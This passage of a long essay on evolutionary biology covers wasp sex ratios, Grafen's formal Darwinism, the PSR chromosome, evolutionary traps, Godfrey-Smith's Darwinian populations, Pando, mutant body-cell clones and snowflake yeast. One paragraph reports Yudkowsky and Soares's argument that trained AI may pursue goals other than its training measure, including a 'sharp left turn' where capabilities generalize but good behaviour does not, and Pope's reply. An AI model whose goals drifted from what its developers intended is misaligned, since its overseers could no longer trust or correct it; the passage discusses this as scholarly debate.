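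Suppose that one mother produces a share s of sons and all the others produce a share r. Every mother has the same number of offspring, so fitness here has to mean something else. We can count the mated females who leave the patch, giving each mother one point for every daughter and one for every female that her sons mate with. Per egg, her score is

W = (1 − s) + s × (females per male in the patch).

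If we measure eggs in clutches, the patch holds n of them, of which s + (n − 1)r are male and the rest female. The number of females per male is therefore n / (s + (n − 1)r) − 1, and the score becomes

W = 1 − 2s + ns / (s + (n − 1)r).

As s increases, W changes at the rate

−2 + n(n − 1)r / (s + (n − 1)r)².

At equilibrium, a mother who produces the same share as everyone else can't gain by changing it slightly. Setting s equal to r and the rate to zero gives 2 = (n − 1)/nr, so

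r = (n − 1)/2n.

The favoured share of sons is 1/4 for two mothers, 1/3 for three and 0.45 for ten, and it approaches Fisher's one half as the number of mothers grows. For one mother it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

To see why selection favours the bias, suppose that every mother lays 100 eggs, half of them sons, and that two mothers share a patch. One of them switches to 25 sons and 75 daughters. The patch now has 125 females and 75 males, so each male mates with 1.67 females on average. The mother who switched scores 75 for her daughters and about 42 for her sons' matings, or 117 in total, while mothers on ordinary patches score 100. Her neighbour scores 133. The switch raises the mother's own score above the population's average but raises her neighbour's even more, which Taylor and Bulmer (1980), in *Local Mate Competition and the Sex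 Ratio*, call a type of local altruism.

The equilibrium is also not the best outcome for the mothers as a group. When a quarter of each mother's offspring are sons, each mother scores 150. If a tenth were sons, each would score 180, but a mother who then switched to a fifth would score 193. Hamilton called his ratio "unbeatable" because no other ratio can do better against it, and he compared the situation to a game. The situation is similar to the prisoner's dilemma, but milder.

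Wasps need a slightly different formula because their unfertilized eggs develop into males and their fertilized eggs into females. This lets a mother control the sex of each egg by releasing or withholding stored sperm. It also affects what each sex is worth to her. A son gets all his genes from his mother. A daughter gets half of hers from her father, and if he is the mother's brother, some of these are copies of the mother's own genes. Inbreeding therefore makes daughters more closely related to their mother but leaves sons unaffected. When Hamilton simulated this for two mothers, he got a ratio between 0.205 and 0.215, clearly below his 1/4. Taylor and Bulmer derived the exact result,

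r = (n − 1)(2n − 1) / n(4n − 1),

which is 3/14, or 0.214, for two mothers and 0.438 for ten.

### What the wasps do

John Werren tested the theory in *Nasonia*. In 1983 he reported that the share of sons rose with the number of mothers, broadly as predicted. In 1980 he had tested a more demanding case, in which a female lays eggs in a host that another has already used. Suppose the first female has laid 10 sons and 90 daughters, and the second adds only ten eggs. If the second lays one son and nine daughters, her daughters and her son's expected mates total 18. If she lays ten sons, they compete with ten rivals for 90 females and can expect 45 mates between them. Werren found that second females who added only a few eggs laid mostly sons, and that the share of sons fell as they added more. Later experiments showed that a female responds mainly to the other females' eggs, and less to the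 females themselves.

Fig wasps allow tests in the wild. One or more females crawl into a fig, lay their eggs in its flowers and usually die there. Their offspring mate inside the fig, so researchers can compare the number of dead mothers with the sex ratio of the young. In 1985 Allen Herre also compared different species. A mother can't know how inbred she is, but selection can adapt a species to its usual degree of inbreeding, which depends on how many mothers normally share a fig. When two mothers share a fig, the proportion of sons favoured by selection should be close to 1/4 in a species where many mothers usually share, and close to 1/6 in one where a mother is nearly always alone.

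*Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* (Greeff and Kjellberg, 2022) combines 36 data sets on 25 species. The direction of the effect is very consistent. Of the 33 data sets that included figs with two mothers, only two showed a smaller share of sons in those figs than in figs with one mother. There is also some evidence for Herre's difference between species.

The numbers fit less well. The share of males is on average 1.5 percentage points lower than the formula predicts in figs with two mothers, and 4.3 points lower in figs with three. It was lower than predicted in 17 of the 20 species with data on three mothers. *Hierarchical selection theory and sex ratios. II* (Frank 1985) had found a similar shortfall. Herre and his colleagues later remarked that, of all the fig wasp data, Hamilton's own fitted his predictions worst. One likely reason is that females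 of the species he studied sometimes fight to the death inside the fig, so some of the dead females he counted may have laid few or no eggs.

Single mothers err in the other direction, producing about 12% sons on average, although in very large broods one male seems to be enough to mate with 24 females. But males also have to chew an exit from the fig for the females, and in one species a lone male succeeds only 63% of the time.

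A more serious difficulty is that a mother's sex ratio can change without any change in her behavior. Fig wasps usually lay most of their sons first. Suppose a mother lays 20 sons and then 160 daughters, which makes 11% sons. If another female gets in her way and she lays only 100 eggs, the missing 80 are all daughters, and the share of sons rises to 20%, close to the prediction for two mothers. *Non-quantitative adjustment of offspring sex ratios in pollinating fig wasps* attributes the whole effect to such interference, based on experiments in southern China. Greeff and Kjellberg think this can't be the full explanation, because in 13 species each mother lays more sons when other females are present. In two species, mothers did so even when experimenters had prevented the other females from producing offspring.

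Laying sons first may itself be an adaptation, since it protects a mother against leaving a brood with no males. But selection need not have fitted the ratio precisely to every number of mothers to produce a rule this simple, and the fitness gains from precision are small. Greeff and Kjellberg calculate that in a population where other mothers produce half sons, a lone mother who produces 10% sons gains 80% in fitness. By contrast, if two mothers lay 210 eggs each and the best number of sons is 45, any number from 42 to 48 gives at least 99.9% of the maximum fitness. The best number also shifts whenever the other mother lays a few more or fewer eggs. They also repeat Steven Orzack's objection that most fig wasp studies report averages. The theory is about individual mothers, and an average can match it even if they don't.

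The original model does not fit wasps of the genus *Sclerodermus*, whose females lay in groups but whose broods remain overwhelmingly female however many mothers there are. Lehtonen, Malabusini and colleagues (2023), in *Individual- and group-level sex ratios under local mate competition*, suggest that a few dominant mothers in each group produce most of the sons and suppress the rest. If so, adding mothers adds few competing families of males, and the original model is wrong to count every mother equally.

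### Mothers as agents

Despite these misfits, *Genomics of sex allocation in the parasitoid wasp Nasonia vitripennis* describes sex allocation as one of the most successful areas of evolutionary biology. Researchers asked what a mother should do to have as many descendants as possible, and this led them to find adjustments of this kind in organisms as different as malaria parasites and fig wasps. This is why many biologists treat organisms as agents that maximize fitness.

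Biologists describe much other behaviour in the same way. For example, they say that honeybee workers eat eggs laid by other workers because they "want" the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha thinks this shorthand adds something to talk of functions, because it attributes a goal to the whole organism rather than a function to one trait. Saying that a wasp is trying to maximize her fitness implies that her wings, sense of smell and handling of sperm all evolved to serve the same end.

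### Grafen's formal Darwinism

The success of the approach in some cases doesn't show that it is generally valid. The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has tried to justify it in general in a series of papers he calls the formal Darwinism project. He begins with the Price equation, applied to gene frequencies, and an *optimization programme*, which specifies the phenotypes available to an individual (its possible bodies and behaviours) and a quantity for it to maximize. In the basic version, the quantity is the individual's expected number of offspring relative to the population's average.

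Grafen then proves links between the two:

- If every individual has the best available phenotype, selection is not expected to change the frequency of any gene, and no other available phenotype would spread if it appeared.
- If all individuals fall equally short of the best, selection again changes nothing, but a better phenotype would spread if it appeared.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, selection changes gene frequencies, and the expected change in each gene depends on its covariance with their success.
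- If selection is changing no gene and no available phenotype could spread, every individual has the best one.

These links connect the biologist's description of an organism choosing well with the geneticist's description of changing gene frequencies. They do not show that a population will reach the optimum, since the better phenotype may never arise or may be reachable only through less fit intermediates.

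Ordinary genetics can also hold a population away from the optimum. Suppose a gene has two versions, A and B. Individuals with one of each have a fitness of 1, and those with two copies of the same version have 0.8. When A and B are equally common, neither has an advantage, so their frequencies stay the same. But half of all offspring are still born with two copies of the same version, because mating breaks up the fitter combination in every generation. The last link therefore holds only if one excludes such cases or counts the combination itself as something that parents pass on.

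The philosopher Jonathan Birch, in *Natural Selection and the Maximization of Fitness* (2016), concluded that neither Grafen's links nor Fisher's theorem establishes a maximization principle of much biological significance. He suggested looking for principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether particular traits evolved under those conditions. Okasha, who according to Wilson helped edit a 2014 special issue of *Biology and Philosophy* on Grafen's project, takes a similar view.

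The basic links also leave out social behaviour, in which one individual's success depends on what others do. Grafen extended them in 2006 using *inclusive fitness*, which counts an individual's own reproduction plus its effects on its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related to it. His extension assumes that these effects add up, but the number of mates that a wasp's sons obtain isn't additive, because it depends on the ratio of her sons to other females' sons.

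In *Does Evolution Lead to Maximizing Behavior?* (2015), Laurent Lehmann, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull modelled social behaviour in a population divided into patches. They asked whether, when no rare mutant can spread, individuals would look as if each were maximizing some goal of its own. In general they found no simple goal that fits. Whether a mutant spreads depends on how its copies do over many generations, including how often they share a patch, and this isn't a property of any one individual's behaviour. The correction for wasp genetics is an example, because a mother's best sex ratio depends on how many females shared patches in earlier generations.

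When selection is weak, however, they found that individuals behave as if they were maximizing a goal that gives some weight to their own payoff, some to what the group would get if everyone acted as they do, and some to doing better than their neighbours. So evolved behaviour can look like maximizing, but the apparent goal may include other individuals' payoffs as well as the organism's own.

### A chromosome that turns daughters into sons

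Hamilton's calculation assumes that the mother's ordinary genes control the sex ratio, but the best ratio depends on which genes control it. In species where males have an X and a Y chromosome, as in humans, a father passes his Y only to his sons, so a Y that could influence which sperm succeed would gain from producing more sons. With two mothers on each patch, Hamilton found that the unbeatable share of sons rises from 1/4 to 1/2 if the father's Y controls it. If the father's X controls it, Taylor and Bulmer's formula gives 1/14.

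If mating is random across the whole population, a Y chromosome that makes its carriers father only sons always has an advantage. Hamilton calculated what would happen if one male in a thousand carried such a Y and each female had two offspring. By the fifteenth generation, the expected number of females was less than one, and the population was extinct.

*Nasonia* has something similar, although wasps have no Y. Some males carry an extra chromosome called *paternal sex ratio*, or PSR. *The paternal-sex-ratio chromosome of Nasonia* (Werren 1991) describes how PSR enters the egg in the sperm and makes all the father's normal chromosomes condense into a useless mass, but survives itself. That leaves PSR and the mother's chromosomes, so the egg develops into a male, as an unfertilized egg would. He then passes PSR on through his sperm. A female would be a worse carrier, because an unpaired chromosome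 often gets lost when eggs form.

PSR destroys every other gene that the father contributed, but it can still spread. In a large population of steady size, where mating is random and mothers fertilize a share x of their eggs, each male mates with x/(1 − x) females on average while PSR is rare. Each of these females would normally leave one surviving daughter, but PSR turns that daughter into a son who carries it. The number of carriers therefore multiplies by x/(1 − x) in each generation. It quadruples if mothers fertilize four fifths of their eggs, and PSR dies out if they fertilize less than half.

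Local mate competition favours mothers who fertilize most of their eggs, which gives PSR more daughters to convert. But local mating also limits its spread. If a mother is the only one on a host and her mate carried PSR, all her offspring are male and have no females to mate with. Werren found that dividing a population into small groups usually reduces the frequency of PSR because carriers compete with one another. *Population genetics of a parasitic chromosome* (Beukeboom and Werren 1992), an experimental study, also describes a factor called maternal sex ratio, which causes nearly all-female families. Mothers transmit it in the cytoplasm of their eggs, outside the nucleus, so sons cannot pass it on.

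Three genetic elements can thus favor different sex ratios in a single brood. The mother's ordinary genes do best with a minority of sons, the factor in the cytoplasm with none, and PSR with only sons. Okasha calls this kind of conflict a failure of *unity of purpose*. He compares unity of purpose with human agency, which requires a person's goals to mostly fit together and their actions to tend to further those goals. A wasp's wings and sense of smell help her reproduce, but a biologist would be wrong to explain an all-male brood as her goal.

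Parasites can cause the same kind of failure. Ants infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* still behave mostly in ways that benefit themselves, but every evening they climb to the top of a blade of grass and clamp themselves there. This makes a sheep more likely to eat them, which the fluke needs to complete its life cycle.

PSR can naturally be called a parasite too, which would preserve the wasp's unity, but it is also a chromosome in the male's own cells, and without it he would have been a female. Whether the wasp has a single purpose therefore depends partly on where one draws the boundary of the organism. Wilson objects more generally that such conflicts don't force anyone to stop describing the organism as an agent. One could say, for instance, that a plant has decided to tolerate genes that make it male-sterile. One could describe the wasp in the same way, but that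 wouldn't help predict anything about the brood, whereas tracing how PSR is transmitted explains why the brood is all male.

Failures like this are common but usually limited. Okasha attributes the limits to mechanisms that suppress conflict inside organisms, such as the fair division of chromosomes among sperm and eggs. Where these mechanisms work, it is reasonable to ask what the organism would do to reproduce most successfully.

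### Carrying out evolved routines

Even an organism with perfect unity of purpose need not be pursuing fitness. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that organisms are better described as executing adaptations than as maximizing fitness. Selection favoured routines that led to reproduction in past environments, and organisms carry out those routines now. In familiar conditions, the two descriptions predict nearly the same behaviour. Their predictions differ when conditions change, because an organism aiming at fitness would change its methods when they stopped working.

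Fig wasps behave as if they execute evolved rules rather than maximize fitness. Females of *Ceratosolen galili* adjust their sex ratio when they share a fig with females of another species, *C. arabicus*, although the sons of the two species don't compete for the same mates. *Differential gene expression is not required for facultative sex allocation* reports no changes in gene activity in the heads of *Nasonia* females that could explain their response to other females. This response probably uses existing nerve circuits. Neither case requires the wasp to represent how many grandchildren she will have.

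The clearest evidence comes from *evolutionary traps*, a term that Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman used in 2002 for cases in which a cue that once led to good choices now leads to bad ones. Male jewel beetles in Western Australia try to mate with discarded beer bottles, whose brown, bumpy glass resembles the females' wing cases. Mayflies find water by the polarized light it reflects, and they lay their eggs on dry asphalt, which reflects light the same way. Both behaviors are responses to the cue and not to the outcome it usually predicts, so they worked while the cue predicted that outcome and fail where it doesn't. *E. coli* does much the same when it swims toward methyl-aspartate.

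An agent with false beliefs can also make such mistakes. If a mayfly mistook asphalt for water, laying eggs there would make sense for a fitness maximizer. Traps therefore don't prove that animals have no goals, and a beetle may well have the goal of mating. But traps do count against the idea that an animal's goal is fitness, particularly when it could detect the failure and persists anyway. People who use contraception are stronger evidence, because many understand that it reduces the number of their descendants and use it for that reason.

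Some writers on AI treat this gap as an analogy for training. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that selection favoured only genetic success but produced humans who want many other things, so training an AI system to score well on some measure may not produce a system that pursues that measure. Soares also predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training but its good behaviour does not. The main reply is Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope points out that selection acts on genomes, which set up the brain's learning and its rewards, whereas most of what a person wants and knows comes from learning within one lifetime. Selection can't edit what an individual brain has learned, but AI training directly adjusts the network that will do the work. He also argues that modern humans are not minds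 trained in an ancestral environment and then moved to a new one, because each person learns in the environment they grow up in. If Pope is right, human evolution is poor evidence about what AI training will produce, though this doesn't show that training will produce the intended goals.

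## Bacteria, aspens and body cells: the conditions for selection

Bacteria in a flask, mice and wasps clearly evolve by natural selection. It is less clear whether the stems of an aspen grove that all grew from one seed do, or the cells of a human body. Stems and cells vary, multiply and pass on their mutations, yet selection among them has never produced anything as complicated as an eye. A population may therefore need to meet more conditions to evolve complex traits than to evolve by natural selection at all.

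### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions: the individuals in a population differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and fitness is heritable. He later revised them, and the version in a 1985 book runs roughly as follows:

- Members of the population vary in their bodies, physiology or behaviour.
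- Some of this variation is heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
- Different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either in the next generation or in later ones.

The later version requires the trait, rather than fitness, to be heritable. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), Godfrey-Smith explains why this is better. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones in one generation, and height makes no difference in the next. Fitness is not heritable here, but height is, and the average height still rises.

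Lewontin's conditions don't require genes, blind mutation or scarce resources. This makes them easy to apply to things other than organisms, such as cells or groups.

Lewontin called the three conditions both necessary and sufficient, but Godfrey-Smith gives counterexamples to both claims. In one, six parents reproduce asexually:

| Parents | Height | Offspring | Heights of the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
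| Three short ones | 1 | 1 each | 1 |
| Two tall ones | 2 | 1 each | 2 |
| One tall one | 2 | 7 | four of height 2, three of height 1 |

The tall parents leave three offspring each on average and the short ones leave one, so the variants differ in fitness. Height is also strongly heritable. A common measure of heritability is the slope of the line that best predicts an offspring's height from its parent's. Here the slope is 0.86, where zero would mean no resemblance. All three conditions hold, but the new generation has six short and six tall members, so the average height is still 1.5.

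This happens because the most fertile parent has the offspring that resemble their parent least. If all the offspring had matched their parents, the average would have risen to 1.75, but the transmission part of the Price equation cancels this gain. The numbers are artificial, but something similar would happen in a real population if most tall individuals were tall because of their genes, while the most fertile ones were tall mainly because of good food.

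To show that the conditions are not necessary, Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of cell, A and B, that reproduce by splitting in two. A splits every day and B every other day. Both types leave exactly two offspring per cell, but A's population doubles each day while B's grows by a factor of only about 1.41, so A takes over.

Godfrey-Smith concludes that people have expected one short statement to be both a recipe and a summary. A recipe gives conditions under which a population will change, but it can guarantee the change only by making strong assumptions, such as exact copying. A summary identifies which changes count as evolution by natural selection, without predicting when they will happen. His own summary is that evolution by natural selection is change due to inherited variation that causes different rates of reproduction. The word "rates" covers the two types of cell, and the word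 "causes" excludes accidents and free riders. For example, in one of Lenski's populations, the mutation that turned the colonies red spread because it shared a genome with a useful mutation, so colony colour evolved, but not by natural selection on colour.

### Replicators and interactors

Richard Dawkins gave a rival account in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He saw evolution as a contest among *replicators*, things that pass on their structure with high fidelity through many rounds of copying. Genes are his main example, and organisms are the temporary "vehicles" that genes build. In 1980 the philosopher David Hull more carefully distinguished replicators from *interactors*, which deal with the environment in ways that determine which replicators leave more copies. In *Nasonia*, the genes are replicators and the wasp is an interactor. Hull thought that an asexual organism could be a replicator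 too, but not a wasp, because her daughters also inherit genes from their father.

In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith objects that selection needs only one kind of thing, a population whose members vary, inherit traits and differ in reproductive success. Height can evolve even if no two individuals are ever the same height, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members of the population. Replicators are one way to produce this resemblance.

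The philosopher Kim Sterelny, in a review of Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), accepts that selection can occur without replicators but doubts that it could produce much without them. He argues that complex traits require very accurate inheritance, and that every feasible system of accurate inheritance depends on replicators, directly or indirectly. Godfrey-Smith had imagined organisms that digest their genes once they have developed and rebuild them from their proteins just before reproducing. Sterelny points out that such organisms would need machinery to turn folded proteins back into a linear code, which is far more complicated than machinery for copying DNA and is probably impossible. Human culture can pass on skills accurately without copying them as a cell copies DNA, but it relies on brains that evolved by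 means of genes. If Sterelny is right, the definition of natural selection shouldn't include replicators, even though selection needs them to produce anything as complex as an eye.

### Godfrey-Smith's graded account

Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book treats the conditions as matters of degree. A *Darwinian population* is any collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. It is a *paradigm* case if selection can build complex adaptations in it, and a *marginal* case if it meets the conditions only weakly. Five features, each of which can be high or low, determine where a population falls between the two.

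*Fidelity of heredity* matters because selection builds complex traits by adding small improvements to earlier ones, and the earlier ones have to survive in the meantime. Suppose that a trait gives a 5% advantage, that it depends on 100 DNA bases, and that an error in any of them ruins it. If u is the chance of an error in each base, a share (1 − u)¹⁰⁰ of the offspring inherit the trait intact. Its bearers gain on the others only if

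1.05 × (1 − u)¹⁰⁰ > 1,

which requires u to be less than about 1 in 2,000. If the trait depends on 10,000 bases, the limit is about 1 in 200,000. *E. coli* does far better than either, with about one error in ten billion bases. But heredity can also be too faithful, because perfect copying would never produce anything new.

*Abundance of variation* determines how many differences among individuals selection can act on. *Smoothness of the fitness landscape* means that similar individuals have similar fitness. In their model of how the eye evolved, for example, Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger assumed that each small gain in sharpness brings a small gain in fitness. In a rugged landscape, the intermediate eyes might give lower fitness than the simplest one.

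*Dependence of success on intrinsic features* is a less familiar condition. If lightning kills one of two identical twins and the other raises a large family, the difference in their success comes from where they were standing. Even when a difference in location is inherited, it does little to change the organisms. Possums tend to live near where they were born, so those born in a good place leave more young there. Over time more of the population lives in that place, but the possums themselves stay the same.

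*Competitive interaction* is the extent to which one individual's reproductive success reduces the success of others.

Burian's review *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2010) describes three more features that Godfrey-Smith uses for *collective reproducers*, whose parts can themselves reproduce, as an animal's cells can. A *bottleneck* is a narrow stage between generations, such as a fertilized egg. A mutation in the egg is copied into every cell of the new body and can change all of it, whereas a mutation in one cell of a large cutting changes only part of the new plant. *Germ line* refers to how far reproduction is limited to specialized parts, such as the cells that make eggs and sperm or the queen of an ant colony. If only these parts reproduce the whole, the others can gain nothing lasting by multiplying at its expense. *Integration* includes division of labour, the parts'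 dependence on one another, and a boundary between inside and outside.

### Three populations compared

The scores below are rough judgements rather than measurements. The last three features apply only to collectives, so they don't apply to single cells.

| Feature | Bacteria in a flask | Stems of an aspen grove | Cells of one human body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity | High | High | High |
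| Abundance of variation | High | Low | Medium |
| Smoothness of the landscape | Fairly high | Unknown | Medium |
| Dependence on intrinsic features | High | Low | High within a tissue, low across generations of people |
| Competitive interaction | High; zero in unlimited broth | Medium, mostly between neighbours | Medium, within tissues |
| Bottleneck | Does not apply | Medium | Does not apply to the cells; high for the body |
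| Germ line | Does not apply | Low | Does not apply to the cells; high for the body |
| Integration | Does not apply | Medium | Does not apply to the cells; high for the body |

Lenski's flasks come close to a paradigm case. The bacteria copy their DNA accurately, but each flask contains so many cells that hundreds of thousands of new mutations arise in it every day. Many improvements have been small, which suggests a fairly smooth fitness landscape, although the long delay before any population used citrate shows that some routes across it are rough. The flask is well mixed, so a cell's success depends mostly on how it grows, not where it is. All the cells also draw on the same glucose.

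#### Pando

Pando is a quaking aspen in Utah that covers about 43 hectares and has some 47,000 stems. The stems look like separate trees, but they all descend from one seed. Shoots come up from the roots, and each can grow into a full-sized trunk. Botanists call each stem a *ramet* and the whole clone a *genet*. If the genet is the individual, a new stem is growth, and Pando has hardly reproduced, since it has three copies of each chromosome and is probably almost sterile. If the stems are individuals, Pando is a large population with a long history. Godfrey-Smith's scale doesn't require a choice between these views, because it measures only how well the stems meet each condition.

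Rozenn Pineau and colleagues sequenced DNA from samples across the grove and in 2024 reported almost 4,000 mutations that arose after the seed germinated. They estimated that Pando is between 16,000 and 80,000 years old, depending mainly on how many mutations their method had missed. Mutations therefore accumulate and pass from stem to stem, but far more than 4,000 arise in one of Lenski's flasks in a day. Neighbouring stems were only slightly more alike genetically than distant ones, which is surprising in a plant that spreads through its roots.

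Nobody has shown that any of these mutations helps a stem produce more stems. A shoot's survival depends heavily on where it comes up, which is an extrinsic feature. Mule deer and cattle eat young shoots, and in 2018 Paul Rogers and Darren McAvoy reported that the grove was successfully replacing its old stems only in a part behind an effective fence.

The way the stems reproduce also makes it hard for selection to reshape them. A shoot develops from a group of root cells, so a new mutation may reach only part of it. Stems have no germ line, because almost any stretch of root can send up shoots. They are also only partly separate individuals, since connected stems can share water and sugars. An aspen grown from seed starts from a single cell, so ordinary aspen populations are much closer to a paradigm case than Pando's stems.

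#### Mutant clones in healthy tissue

Body cells are more like bacteria than Pando's stems are. Each cell copies its DNA accurately, and some mutations help a cell's descendants displace their neighbours. In 2018 Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues sequenced small pieces of normal-looking oesophagus from nine people aged 20 to 75. They found strong selection for mutations in 14 genes linked to cancer. In the middle-aged and older donors, between 12% and 80% of the cells had mutations in *NOTCH1*, one of these genes.

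Researchers using more sensitive methods have since found the same process in many more people. In a 2025 study of cells from inside the cheeks of 1,042 volunteers, Andrew Lawson, Federico Abascal and colleagues found that selection favoured mutations in 46 genes, and they counted more than 62,000 mutations that probably gave their cells an advantage.

A clone can win this competition without becoming cancerous. Martincorena and colleagues found that *NOTCH1* mutations were several times more common in healthy oesophagus than in oesophageal cancers. Bartomeu Colom and colleagues showed in 2021 that mutant clones in the mouse oesophagus can crowd out very small tumours. Cancer usually takes several mutations, and a clone can benefit from some of them one at a time, so this fitness landscape has at least some gentle slopes.

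Selection among body cells still builds very little, because its results disappear when the person dies. A mutant clone in the oesophagus may grow for 50 years, but none of its cells will contribute to a child. A cell's long-term success depends far more on being in the ovaries or testes than on anything it can do. Godfrey-Smith calls this *de-Darwinizing*, meaning that cells became a more marginal Darwinian population than their single-celled ancestors when they became parts of animals. A worker ant's cells have even less chance of long-term success than a person's, because most workers leave no offspring.

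The germ line does not completely remove this kind of selection. In 2025 Matthew Neville and colleagues reported that mutations in 40 genes help the cells that make sperm to multiply. Most of these genes are linked to developmental disorders or a higher risk of cancer in children. They estimated that, partly because of this selection, 3 to 5% of the sperm of middle-aged and older men carry a disease-causing mutation. Selection among sperm-making cells can therefore harm the children who develop from the sperm.

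A few cancers have outlived the body they came from. One began in a single dog and has spread to others during mating for several thousand years. When Adrian Baez-Ortega and colleagues compared 546 of these tumours in 2019, they found little sign of ongoing positive selection. Most of the mutations had accumulated by drift. This cancer has had far more time than an ordinary tumour to evolve something complex, but the extra time has evidently not been enough.

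### Why competition matters

Lewontin used two strains of bacteria to argue that selection does not need competition. The bacteria have more broth than they can use, and one strain divides faster than the other. If the fast strain doubles every 20 minutes and the slow one every 30, and each starts with 1,000 cells, then after five hours there are about 33 million fast cells and one million slow ones. The fast strain's share has risen from 50% to 97%, although neither strain has affected the other. Godfrey-Smith treats this as a minimal case of natural selection, with heredity and differences in fitness but no competitive interaction.

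How much competition matters depends on what we are trying to explain. A *distribution explanation* starts from the existing variants and accounts for why some are common and others rare. An *origin explanation* accounts for how a population came to contain a certain kind of individual at all. Selection can help explain an origin by multiplying an intermediate form, as it did with the resistant cells in the streptomycin experiment.

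For this purpose, the important quantity is the number of suitable cells, and competition links it to their share of the population. If a flask can hold only 500 million cells, a strain that makes up 1% of them can take over only by displacing the rest. As it does, it grows from 5 million cells to nearly 500 million, so the next mutation has about a hundred times as many cells in which to occur. In unlimited broth, the fast strain would have just as many cells even if the slow one grew equally fast.

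Lewens, a philosopher reviewing Godfrey-Smith's textbook, questions its account of how scarcity helps selection produce new traits. An intermediate form can become numerous without scarcity. When rabbits spread rapidly through Australia, the fittest multiplied, but so did many of the less fit, and new mutations could arise in all of them. Scarcity also doesn't guarantee large numbers. If a population falls from 1,000 to 100 while a variant's share rises from 10% to 50%, the number of individuals with the variant halves.

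Over long periods, an increase in one variant more reliably means a decrease in another, because resources never stay abundant. If a bacterium and its descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would weigh more than the Earth in less than two days. Complex traits take far longer than that to evolve, so resources must be limited for most of that time.

In *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022), the philosopher John Matthewson defends Godfrey-Smith's claim that competition over reproduction is a core feature of the populations in which selection works best. But he thinks the account also needs the biologist Alan Templeton's idea of *exchangeability*, roughly the ability of one individual to take another's place. A heron and a crab that eat the same small fish compete for food, so competition alone would put them in one population. Exchangeability separates them, because the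 heron's descendants could never fill the crab's role on the seabed.

Not all body cells are exchangeable with one another. A *NOTCH1* clone can replace other cells in the lining of the oesophagus, but its descendants will never replace neurons. For selection, a human body is therefore more like many small populations, most of which can't exchange members, than one population of trillions of cells.

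### Objections to the graded account

Some critics doubt that anyone could measure these features. It isn't clear how to quantify the smoothness of a landscape, or whether a score of 0.6 for competition means the same in a forest as in a flask. In Dennett and colleagues, the biologist David Queller agrees but thinks the features are still useful for comparing populations. Sterelny finds competitive interaction too simple even for that. A tree in a large forest competes with its neighbours, and they compete with theirs, but two trees a kilometre apart hardly affect each other. A single score can't distinguish such a chain from a population in which everyone competes weakly with everyone else.

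Sterelny's main objection is that selection can also build on features that aren't intrinsic to an organism. A termite's success depends on its mound and its relations with other termites, and selection has made both very elaborate. He suggests that what matters is why offspring resemble their parents. Selection can build on the resemblance if it comes from something the organisms control, but not if parents and offspring only happen to be born in the same place. This looks like an improvement, because it still explains why selection can't build on the possums' good location, and it doesn't imply that termite mounds should be simple.

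Godfrey-Smith also argues that selection can produce complex things that are not members of any good Darwinian population. Some acacia trees grow hollow thorns in which ants live, and the ants protect the tree from animals that would eat it. The partnership is an intricate adaptation, but it does not reproduce as a unit, since a young acacia usually gets its ants from elsewhere. Godfrey-Smith holds that the ants and the acacias are two good populations, and that each evolved with the other as part of its environment. He adds that one ant species effectively sterilizes its tree by removing nearly all the buds. This supports his description, because it would be strange behaviour in a part of a single organism.

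Queller wants to apply the scale to genes, which Godfrey-Smith regards as marginal cases. Genes vary, compete, and pass on their structure more faithfully than organisms do. But it is hard to decide where one gene ends and the next begins, because chromosomes exchange pieces in every generation. Queller therefore treats each variable position in the DNA, often a single base, as having its own population. This makes the boundaries clear, but Godfrey-Smith points out that such a population can contain only four kinds of member, so nothing new can arise once all four exist. A base also owes much of its success to the bases around it, which lowers its score for intrinsic features.

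Some larger stretches of DNA fit the scale better. One example is the mouse *t* haplotype. Reversed sections in it largely prevent it from exchanging DNA with the normal chromosome, so the whole haplotype passes from parent to offspring as a unit.

### Snowflake yeast

If populations can move along these scales, an experiment should be able to show it. Baker's yeast normally lives as single cells that separate after dividing. In 2012 William Ratcliff, Michael Travisano and colleagues reported an experiment in which they grew yeast in shaken tubes. Once a day they let the tubes stand briefly, then started the next culture with only the cells that had sunk to the bottom. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days branching, snowflake-shaped clusters had taken over in all ten populations.

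The clusters form because daughter cells stay attached to their mothers, which happens when a single gene, *ACE2*, loses its function. As a cluster grows, its cells press against one another until a branch breaks off and grows into a new cluster. Clusters vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so selection can act on them as well as on the cells. Each branch descends from the one cell at its base, so a mutation in that cell is present throughout the branch. This gives snowflake yeast a bottleneck that arose without selection for it.

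Ratcliff's group continued the experiment, and in 2023 Ozan Bozdag and colleagues reported the results after 600 rounds of selection. Yeast that grew without using oxygen had formed clusters visible to the naked eye, about 20,000 times larger than the early ones. Their cells had become longer and their branches had tangled together, so breaking one connection no longer split the cluster. Populations that depended on oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because oxygen can't reach the middle of a large cluster. In 2025 Kai Tong and colleagues found that the yeast had doubled its number of chromosomes within the first 50 days and kept the extra copies for the next 950. The extra chromosomes made the cells larger, and larger cells form larger clusters, so a change inside the cell had spread because of its effect on the group.

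Snowflake yeast is still far from the animal end of the scale. It has no germ line, because any living cell can end up at the base of a new cluster, and its cells depend on one another for little beyond staying attached. Critics have pointed out that yeast may have had multicellular ancestors, which could have made clusters easier to evolve, and that the experimenters decided which yeast to keep. Matthew Herron and colleagues avoided both problems in 2019 by using a single-celled green alga with no known multicellular ancestors and a predator that eats single cells more easily than clusters. Within about 750 generations, multicellular forms had evolved in two of the five populations that lived with the predator and in none of those without it.

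## The biosphere: selection by persistence without reproduction

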